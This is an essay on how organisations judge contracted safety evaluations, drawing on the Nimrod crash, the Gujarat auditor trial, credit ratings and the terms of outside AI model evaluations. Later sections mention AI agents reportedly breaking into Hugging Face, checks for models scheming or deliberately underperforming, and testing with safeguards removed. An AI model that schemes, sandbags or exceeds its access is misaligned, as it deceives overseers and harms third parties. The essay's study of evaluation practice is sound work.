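On paper, BAE Systems' work had passed two checks. A second check is valuable if the second reader can catch what the first missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reader has a 70% chance of noticing a serious gap. Two careful readers working independently would both miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the second signs because the first seems satisfied, the gap gets through 30% of the time, the same as with one reader. In the Nimrod case, neither the project team nor QinetiQ read the work carefully,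 so each party's signature mostly gave the others false reassurance.

QinetiQ's independence from BAE Systems did not help, partly because nobody had settled what QinetiQ was meant to do. Haddon-Cave blamed QinetiQ for never clarifying its role and for sending someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. He also blamed the project team for failing to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. A sponsor that hires an adviser to make up for its own weakness still has to specify the adviser's work and check whether the adviser does it. The project team could have checked by asking QinetiQ for its written comments on the reports.

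BAE Systems accepted part of the criticism in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), acknowledging failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologising. It also said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Investigators never recovered most of the wreckage, so they could identify only a probable source of the fuel. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it, and the duct was the hazard the safety case had left open.

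Counting the open hazards in a report takes no knowledge of aircraft, so the project team could have caught most of what it missed before signing. The later decision to call the fire risk tolerable did need engineering judgement. According to the Review, the people involved at both stages assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Even an amateur could have questioned that assumption, because the Nimrod had carried its permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 of those years when work on the safety case began. Much of its good record therefore predated one of the features that probably caused the fire.

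### When the Ministry lost its expertise

Haddon-Cave blamed the project team's failings partly on years of savings and reorganisation at the Ministry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his report, traces these to a defence review in 1998. The Ministry's logistics organisation, which included the team, had to cut its output costs by 20% over about five years. The Ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, its full airworthiness audits ended, and its aircraft engineering skills declined. The Nimrod team's leader told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when the Ministry removed a level of oversight above him.

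Some critics think Haddon-Cave began his account too late. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* accuses him of ignoring audits and senior officials' evidence of an earlier policy to run down the airworthiness system. The same critics argue, in *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, that the Ministry cut direct spending on airworthiness by 28% three times in succession from 1991. If each cut applied to what remained after the previous one, the three together removed about 63% of that spending (1 − 0.72³ ≈ 0.63). They say the later 20% saving had little or no effect on airworthiness.

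The critics are partly defending officers whom Haddon-Cave blamed, and they don't give enough support for their budget figures. But his own chapter contains evidence for an earlier date. An RAF team that began reviewing the Nimrod fleet in 1997 reported in July 1998 that the fleet was short of people and losing experience, and that visits over the previous two years had found much the same. The 1998 defence review can't have caused these existing shortages. It probably made them worse, though, since the project team was under pressure to deliver savings while it was supposed to be supervising the safety case.

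If the critics are right, the Ministry had been losing the ability to judge airworthiness work for about a decade before it commissioned the safety case. A sponsor can easily miss this, because contractors keep delivering reports and someone keeps signing them. People who do notice may not be taken seriously, as when officials dismissed the 1998 warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

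### Borrowing expertise

Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry bring its safety cases back in-house. That is sensible for an organisation that can recruit the specialists it needs, but many sponsors can't, because contractors want the same few people. These sponsors have to borrow expertise, which they can do in several ways.

#### Contractors in the sponsor's own staff

ONR allows a company to use *embedded contractors*, people from outside firms who go through the company's own induction and competence checks and work to its procedures. They can act as the intelligent customer and need no more supervision than an employee would. (The embedded evaluators in AI companies have a different job. An embedded contractor helps the sponsor to judge other people's work, while an embedded evaluator examines the company that hosts it.)

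Bringing in staff from an outside firm gets a sponsor expertise quickly. An AI company with no biologists could bring in two or three to write the specification for a biological weapons test and interpret the results. The sponsor pays the firm's margin on top of their wages and has to teach them how its systems work. Much of what they learn leaves with them when the contract ends. ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure arrangement and wants companies to justify the balance between employees and other staff. It is also wary of staff on loan from a parent company, who must not return to it, individually or as a group, unless the company has arranged for continuity.

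Embedding an outside expert works badly if the expert's employer has or wants the main contract, because the expert may then have to reject a colleague's report. It can also fail if nearly everyone who understands the subject is embedded, because no employee can then judge whether the embedded experts are competent.

ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) recognises that a licensee may not know every system that matters for safety in detail, and may rely on a "responsible designer", an outside organisation with a formal duty to maintain that knowledge. But under ONR's intelligent customer guide, the licensee can never count the designer as part of its own core capability. When a licensee is building a new plant, ONR expects its in-house knowledge to grow and the designer's role to shrink as the plant approaches operation. A hospital that buys an AI system depends on the developer in a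 similar way, usually with no plan to reduce that dependence.

#### A standing adviser that cannot bid for the work

A sponsor with a steady flow of technical decisions can keep a permanent outside adviser and bar it from competing for the work it advises on. The American government does this through federally funded research and development centres. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit founded in 1960, runs one that advises the American military on space systems that other companies build. Under federal purchasing rules, these centres can see government and supplier data, including commercially sensitive data, that an ordinary contractor could not. In return, they must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for federal contracts, except for the contract to run a centre.

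The adviser can have this access because it is barred from competing with suppliers. Suppliers would be reluctant to show their designs to an adviser that might later bid against them, and an adviser hoping to win the main contract would have a reason to find fault with whoever held it. A long relationship also lets the adviser remember past problems that a sponsor with high staff turnover may have forgotten.

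The sponsor has to pay for this continuity even in quiet years, because a good adviser can't assemble a team of specialists each time a question arrives. That is probably too expensive for one hospital or city government, although a group of them could share an adviser. An adviser whose income depends on one customer may also hesitate to tell that customer something unwelcome, and the sponsor's staff may start passing on the adviser's conclusions without thinking about them. Haddon-Cave wrote that the Nimrod team "outsourced its thinking". A better adviser than QinetiQ might have caught the open hazards but would not necessarily have fixed that problem, since the team would still have been unable to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

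#### A panel of experts

The cheapest option is usually to assemble a few experts for one decision. The sponsor pays for some weeks of their time and has to organize the records for them. Experts from outside the field can be useful because they haven't absorbed its assumptions.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving the people overseeing it. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the safety case writers' tendency to look for evidence that supported their argument. They found it unclear what the safety case was for and which decisions it supported. They also pointed out that the tests covered the model's behaviour in particular tasks, while the claim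 was that it lacked a dangerous capability altogether.

DeepMind surely knew more about its model than the reviewers did, but the reviewers found important weaknesses in the case by comparing its claim with the evidence. A sponsor's staff could learn to make at least some of those comparisons. The weaknesses don't show that the model was dangerous. They also don't show that DeepMind's research was careless, because the reviewers applied the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, which is more demanding than the standard for research.

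A panel's main weakness is that it disbands once it has reported. If the contractor submits a revised analysis two months later, the sponsor again has nobody who can assess it. The panel also sees only the records that the sponsor or the contractor chooses to provide, and answers only the question it was given. Panel members may disagree, and a sponsor with no expertise can't easily tell whether a lone dissenter is mistaken or is the only member who has seen the problem before. The sponsor can at least ask both sides what evidence would settle the matter and whether anyone has collected it.

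### Judging work without being able to do it

The intelligent customer rule seems impossible to meet, because a sponsor that could judge everything a contractor did would hardly need the contractor. Borrowing an adviser doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to judge the adviser.

The objection fails because judging a piece of work often takes much less skill than doing it, as with checking the size of the test pieces in the Columbia case or counting the open hazards in the Nimrod case. The sponsor also knows its own operation and the decision it has to make, which the contractor may not.

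*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, draws a parallel between Nimrod and a butcher whose mishandling of bought-in products caused an outbreak of disease. The butcher's written hygiene plan claimed quality awards he did not have, which anybody could have checked with a phone call. It gave physically impossible cooling times for meat, which somebody could have discovered in an afternoon with a thermometer. It also left out the products he bought in, an omission nobody could have noticed from the plan alone but which was obvious to anyone who knew what the shop sold. The inspectors missed all this even though food hygiene was their job, so expertise was evidently not enough to make them check.

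A sponsor needs less expertise than its contractor, but someone on its staff must be able to say what decision the evaluation is for and what result would change that decision. That person must also understand the main steps of the argument well enough to see which rest on measurements and which on someone's judgement, and must be able to compare the test conditions with the conditions of use. The sponsor should also know when a question is beyond its staff, and whom to ask.

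The objection is partly right, because a sponsor that asks all the right questions could still miss a plausible mistake in the middle of a long calculation or a set of invented measurements. To find those, it needs an expert who goes through the work in detail or an independent test of the results.

The sponsor must also be able to refuse the work. It can reject a report that doesn't adequately support its conclusion, without having to prove the report wrong. If the contractor can't explain why a method applies to the case, the sponsor can send the work back even if it doesn't know whether the method would have given the right answer. This will sometimes delay a sound system, and a sponsor that rejects everything it finds difficult will soon have no contractors. But the alternative is to require sceptics to prove that the system is dangerous, as NASA did with Columbia.

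Refusing a contractor's work also takes time, money and authority. An official who would miss a savings target by sending a report back has a strong reason not to read it closely. ONR accepts that commercial considerations may influence what a company contracts out, but says they should not outweigh safety and that the company must keep the ability to make and carry out its own safety decisions. The person who judges the work should therefore be able to stop it, or have direct access to somebody who can.

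A sponsor can find out whether it has this competence by asking its own staff a few questions, preferably without the contractor in the room:

- Who can refuse this work, and who takes over if that person leaves?
- What decision is the evaluation for, and what result would change it?
- In what conditions has anybody compared the method with reality, and how does this case differ?
- What has the contractor left unfinished, and who has agreed to accept each gap?
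- Which parts of the report has each person who signed it actually read?
- If an outside adviser supplied the judgement, who wrote the adviser's instructions, and what else does the adviser hope to sell?
- When did the sponsor last send a report back, and what was wrong with it?

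## Choosing and paying an evaluator whose interests differ from the sponsor's

A sponsor that can judge an evaluation still has to hire somebody to carry it out, and that evaluator's income usually depends in some way on what it reports. An evaluator that wants another contract, or wants to finish quickly, may leave out a doubtful result without lying. The sponsor can reduce this risk by changing who chooses the evaluator, where the money comes from and how likely somebody is to check the work. Looking for honest people helps little. A randomised trial in India found that such changes made evaluators' reports much more truthful.

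### How interests diverge without fraud

Ordinary features of a contract can pull an honest evaluator away from what the sponsor needs:

- The evaluator hopes that the client will hire it again, and clients remember who delayed their launch.
- It may sell the same client something else. A firm that earns $50,000 from a safety audit and $1 million from consulting has far more to lose than the audit fee.
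- The client has a deadline. If a serious fault turns up two days before it, the evaluator must deliver either a late report or an incomplete one.
- Under a fixed fee, every extra test comes out of the evaluator's profit.
- The contract may cover only part of the system, and nobody pays the evaluator to follow up a hazard it notices elsewhere.
- An evaluator that approved last year's version has to admit its own mistake if it reports the same fault this year. BAE Systems was in a similar position with the Nimrod, its predecessors' aircraft.

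Evaluators may not notice that they are giving way to these pressures. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, a study of Italian town auditors, Vannutelli (2022) argues that even auditors who aren't corrupt are probably unconsciously biased towards whoever hires them. If so, a signed declaration of impartiality gives little assurance, since a biased evaluator can sign it in good faith.

### Conflicts of interest in American procurement law

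American law on government purchasing recognises three classes of *organisational conflict of interest*:

- *Impaired objectivity* means that a contractor's other interests could bias its judgement, as when it evaluates a product made by its own sister company.
- *Biased ground rules* means that a contractor helps to set the terms of a competition that it may later enter. A firm might write the specification for a safety test and then bid to run it.
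- *Unequal access to information* means that a contractor learns something confidential under one contract, such as a rival's designs, that gives it an unfair advantage in winning another.

Impaired objectivity is the obvious danger in a safety evaluation, but biased ground rules can do as much harm. A firm that both specifies and sells tests has a reason to specify tests it already knows how to run, whether or not they suit the system. Unequal access mainly hurts competitors, but it also hurts the sponsor if a developer shows the evaluator less for fear of helping a rival.

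The three classes come from case law. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, a law firm's briefing, traces them to a 1995 Government Accountability Office decision in a contract dispute. Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, implies them without stating them. A 2022 Act required the government to add definitions to the regulation, according to the notice in the Federal Register, and in January 2025 officials proposed some, along with moving the rules to Part 3. But the three classes still rested on case law after officials rewrote the regulation later that year. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that they left the definitions and the rules out of the new Part 3 and promised a policy later. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* also reports that they left the proposal to a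 separate rule-making.

The law also covers only some of the pressures on an evaluator. According to *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, a conflict under the 2025 proposal arises from a contractor's other activities or its relationships with other organisations. A firm with no other business could have no such conflict and still make more money by testing less, because the incentive comes from the fee in its own contract. A sponsor that checks only for conflicts of interest would miss this incentive.

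### When honesty pays

A simple model shows what a sponsor can change. Suppose that an evaluator gains V by softening a report. Somebody finds out with probability q, and the evaluator then loses L. On average, softening the report is worth V − qL, so honesty pays only if

qL > V

If V is $2 million and L is $10 million, q must exceed 20%. V includes the next contract and any money the evaluator saves on tests. L includes lost clients, damages and perhaps a licence. (If exposure also costs the evaluator its gain, q only has to exceed V/(V + L), or about 17%.)

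If only an accident can expose the evaluator, q will usually be too low. An unsafe system with a 1% chance of an accident each year has about a 4.9% chance of at least one in five years. Even if investigators always traced the accident to the report, L would have to be about $41 million to outweigh a V of $2 million. Many evaluators don't have that much to lose. If a firm is worth $5 million, a court can't take more than that from it, so q must exceed 40% for the same V.

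Checking the work itself can raise q much faster, especially if the evaluator softens many reports. Suppose the sponsor repeats a random 20% of the evaluator's visits and a repeat always exposes a false reading. An evaluator that falsifies a reading on one visit has a 20% chance of exposure, which rises to about 89% (1 − 0.8^10) if it falsifies readings on ten.

The model leaves out the many evaluators who would report honestly even when it cost them money. But these evaluators may not get the work. If nine out of ten evaluators are strict and the companies being evaluated choose among all ten, the lenient one can end up with most of the contracts without anybody changing their behaviour.

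### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to its regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant originally hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement.

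The old system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the trial, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports profitably.

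The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges that could not audit these plants themselves made *back-checks*, independent repeats of a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
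- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. The colleges also visited a sample of those plants without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare both groups of reports with independent measurements. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

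| Share of readings | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulates: auditor reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: back-check found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported far too many readings just under the limit.

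Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported readings as compliant about 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the trial. However, the reform did not reduce the number of missing reports, and roughly 30% of plants in both groups submitted none.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports this as a 28% cut. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. These plants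 had the most to fear from a truthful report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator usually threatened to close the plant or cut off its power, but it rarely did so for small breaches.

The size of that average effect depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but the cost figure leaves out part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

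#### Which parts made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks.

The evidence on pay for accuracy is weaker. When this incentive began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But every auditor under the new rules got the incentive at once, so the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors at the other plants became more accurate after a back-check, presumably because they realised they might be checked again.

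The researchers think the parts depend on each other, and the model helps explain why. If nobody checks, q is close to zero, and an auditor can take a higher fee and measure nothing. If plants choose their auditors, being lenient still helps auditors win work even with back-checks, so V stays high. Random assignment removes much of V, but auditors still can't take measurements that the fee doesn't cover.

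The trial is evidence only about auditors' motives. The auditors and the colleges used the same technology and procedures, so both would have missed any pollutant those methods failed to detect. The regulator could also check an auditor cheaply by sending a second team to the same chimney. A sponsor that buys an opinion on whether an aircraft is safe has no such easy check.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Its regulator approved the changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, and since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random for a set fee. The back-checks had not started by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funded the trial. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been to blame. If the researchers are right about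 how the parts fit together, the other parts depend on the back-checks that Gujarat left out. India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The article lists auditors' independence and funding among the unresolved issues.

### Who pays for ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After it switched, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, but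 only for bonds where higher expected fees or a weaker borrower made the conflict of interest greater.

That pattern is hard to explain as a general change in standards, which should have raised the other ratings too. But it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since Standard & Poor's could have been too harsh before 1974. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, which comes closer to testing accuracy, Mählmann (2011) found that firms with a longer relationship with their agency had better ratings than similar firms but did not default less often. This suggests that at least part of their rating advantage was undeserved.

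Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found a similar pattern in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when the same individual had audited the factory before. Unlike in Gujarat, the payment arrangements were not assigned at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

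Having the people who rely on a rating pay for it doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest, because they may want a favourable result too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, examined Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against badly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them hold less capital against a high-yielding bond. A sponsor with a launch date to meet can want a favourable safety evaluation just as much.

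An evaluator's owners can also give it a conflict of interest. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than Standard & Poor's did when they came from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. Changing who paid the fee would not have removed that conflict.

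The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by borrowers, arguing that it gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. As evidence, the paper cites the lower default rates of higher-rated bonds, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. However, ratings can all be too high even if they rank bonds correctly. The ranking may be enough for an investor choosing between two bonds, but someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to use needs to know the level of risk.

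### Random auditors in Italy and assigned auditors in Korea

In 2011 Italy stopped letting mayors choose the auditors of their towns' finances and began drawing them at random. Each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli could compare towns that had already switched with towns still waiting. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% were serving a second term. Afterwards, both figures were 1% or less. The towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, largely because they collected more property tax.

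This reform covered a whole national system, so it usefully supplements a two-year trial in two regions. But Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. Italian auditors advise on budgets as well as checking them, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. In 2019 the larger towns regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committees.

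In Korea, a listed company can choose its auditor for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for the next three. In *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, Kim and Kim associate the system with better reporting, which they judge mainly by whether companies artificially smooth their profits from year to year. A Korean-language study of the system's first three years, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, found that audit quality fell on average but improved where the previous auditor had served for six years or more. A plausible explanation is that changing auditors always means losing some knowledge of the company, and this is worthwhile only if the old auditor had become too close to it.

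### What the remedies cost

*Assignment by a third party* prevents the company under evaluation from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it also prevents anyone from choosing the best one. A random draw is reasonable if everyone on the list can do the work, as with a standard pollution test, but it is a poor way to find one of the few people who understand an unusual system. Evaluators will also lobby whoever decides who belongs on the list. In Korea, companies have complained about having to pay whatever fee their appointed auditor demands, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*.

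A pool can deal with that complaint by fixing the fee, but then its managers have to know what good work costs. The Gujarat researchers used the regulator's own charges for taking and analysing samples, and ended up paying nearly twice the going rate. Even so, they estimate that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. For less standardised work, nobody may have a price list. A flat fee from a pool also rewards skimping as much as a flat fee from a client does, unless somebody checks. (Proposals to pay AI evaluators from pooled funds face both difficulties.)

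Rotation limits how close an evaluator can get to a client, but each new evaluator has to learn the system from the beginning. Where that takes a long time, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Rotation also does little if the client picks the successor. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were reporting false readings on a large scale.

Making evaluators liable for bad reports raises L if they have enough money or insurance to pay. They will pass the cost on in their fees. They may also refuse the riskiest systems, which most need evaluating, or fill their reports with so many qualifications that no court could hold them to anything. Liability works best when the contract says what the evaluator had to do, because a court can then check whether the evaluator did so without deciding whether the accident was foreseeable.

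*Bans on other business* remove the consulting contracts that might make an evaluator hesitate to criticize a client. After accounting scandals and the 2008 crisis, American law restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies may sell to the clients they assess. But a firm that may sell only evaluations depends more on each evaluation client, so a ban can increase the pressure it was meant to reduce. Some of the best experts will also prefer consulting and leave evaluation.

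A sponsor can adopt some of these measures without waiting for a law. It can choose the evaluator at random from a short list of firms it has already judged competent, and bar that firm from any work to fix the faults it finds. It can pay for each test, whatever the result. Paying per test rewards unnecessary tests, so the sponsor has to agree the list of tests first. It can also put someone who isn't responsible for the launch date in charge of the contract.

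### When reputation is enough

Evaluators often reply that they have good reason to be accurate because their business depends on their reputation. This is more convincing when an evaluator has many clients. One with 20 clients worth $2 million each could lose $40 million if it were caught softening a report to keep one of them, so honesty is more profitable if the chance of being caught is above 5%. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one client has little other business to lose.

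The size of the loss also depends on who chooses the evaluator. If investors or customers choose, a reputation for accuracy brings in work. In Gujarat, the polluting plants chose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency could be worth more. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices there.

People must also find out about mistakes soon enough to punish them, which is unlikely when a system rarely fails. Investors in Mählmann's study seemed to see through some of the generous ratings, since they paid less for bonds from firms that had long relationships with their rating agency. But professional investors have data on thousands of bonds and their defaults, and few buyers of safety evaluations have anything comparable. Duflo and colleagues accept that evaluators have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with only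 a few firms, but add that recent American experience shows this incentive isn't reliably enough.

### When the independent evaluator knows least

The people who know a system best usually built it, work for its owner or have evaluated it for years. A sponsor that insists on complete independence may end up with an evaluator who has never seen a similar system.

In Italy, about 60% of the auditors in the new pool had never audited a town before, yet in small towns the improvement came largely from these newcomers. The improvement was also concentrated in towns at least an hour's journey from the auditor's home. The newcomers had as much general accounting experience as the old auditors, though, and most of that experience carries over from auditing companies to auditing towns. According to the summary of another version of the paper, the gains were larger where auditors had more expertise.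 Vannutelli takes this as a sign of a possible trade-off between bias and information.

Where the knowledge is more specialised, an insider and an outsider can be about equally useful to the sponsor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider finds 80% of serious defects and reports half of those, while an outsider finds 40% and reports 95% of them. The sponsor hears of 40% of the defects from the insider and 38% from the outsider. If it hires both and the defects each fails to report are independent, it hears of about 63% (1 − 0.60 × 0.62). In practice they will miss more of the same defects than this assumes, so the gain will be smaller.

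It is often cheaper to have the contractor's own experts explain an analysis to an outsider, who then judges it. In the Columbia case, Boeing's senior engineers could have explained the limits of the Crater model to somebody outside Boeing, who could have judged how far to trust its prediction.

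## The terms on which AI companies engage outside safety evaluators

Outside evaluators of the leading AI models work largely on terms that the developers set. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised them much more access and freedom, and over the next two months the evaluators and the companies negotiated what that meant. Some of the terms they argued over affect whether an evaluator reaches the right conclusions, while others affect only how much of those conclusions other people get to see.

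### The evaluators and their money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors fund it, and it accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of model use that customers normally pay for. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, CNBC (2026) reported, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

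NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* lists several reasons METR has disclosed to doubt its independence. The companies give it free computing and access to unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It worked out of a research centre that also hosted some of their staff, and people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which doesn't address the personal relationships. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably had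 contact with the companies at some point.

The other specialist groups are small too. Apollo Research looks for signs of scheming. The nonprofit Transluce examines whether a company's own tests capture how its models behave, and SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. According to NPR, the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Faculty has far more money behind it because it belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That is an average of $200 million a year from each, nearly three times what METR had raised in its best six months. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work.

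Government institutes depend on the companies for access, though not for money. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American institute, part of the Department of Commerce, test new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The British institute had already tested one of Anthropic's models before its release.

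All of these groups except Accenture are tiny compared with AI companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. The six people METR placed inside Anthropic in October 2026 made up more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff.

### Terms that affect what the evaluator finds

The company usually starts the engagement. Anthropic approached METR about measuring the speed of its research. OpenAI brought in METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source developers, in the summer of 2026. A company that starts an evaluation can also steer it towards a question with a reassuring answer. If it asks a biologist whether its model can help design a virus, the biologist won't report on whether the company's staff follow their own safety rules.

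OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to report favourably. But evaluators still value being invited back, even without a fee, much as Gujarat's auditors valued the next contract. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

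What an outside evaluation can show depends heavily on which version of the model the testers receive. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outside testers received early *checkpoints*, or versions saved before the model was finished, along with selected results from OpenAI's own tests. Those working on biology and hacking could test the model both with and without its safeguards. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous request that it could easily have answered, so testing only that version would show how well the refusals work but little about what an attacker could get by defeating them. Several groups could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. If OpenAI continued training the model after these tests, applying their results to the released version was an extrapolation.

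Outside evaluators often have very little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, according to its own disclosure, which NPR reported. It reduced the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A short test is more likely to miss a model's abilities because getting a model to perform at its best takes trial and error.

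The Hugging Face investigation shows that a few extra days can affect which records evaluators see. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have drawn their conclusions from incomplete records, perhaps without knowing what was missing.

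### Terms that affect what readers learn

An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to disclose its findings. In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. The contracts required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. They also treated an evaluator's own results as OpenAI's confidential information if the model was still unreleased when the evaluator wanted to publish. If OpenAI had cancelled a release because of bad test results, the evaluator would have needed permission to say why. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and others that had come out after such reviews.

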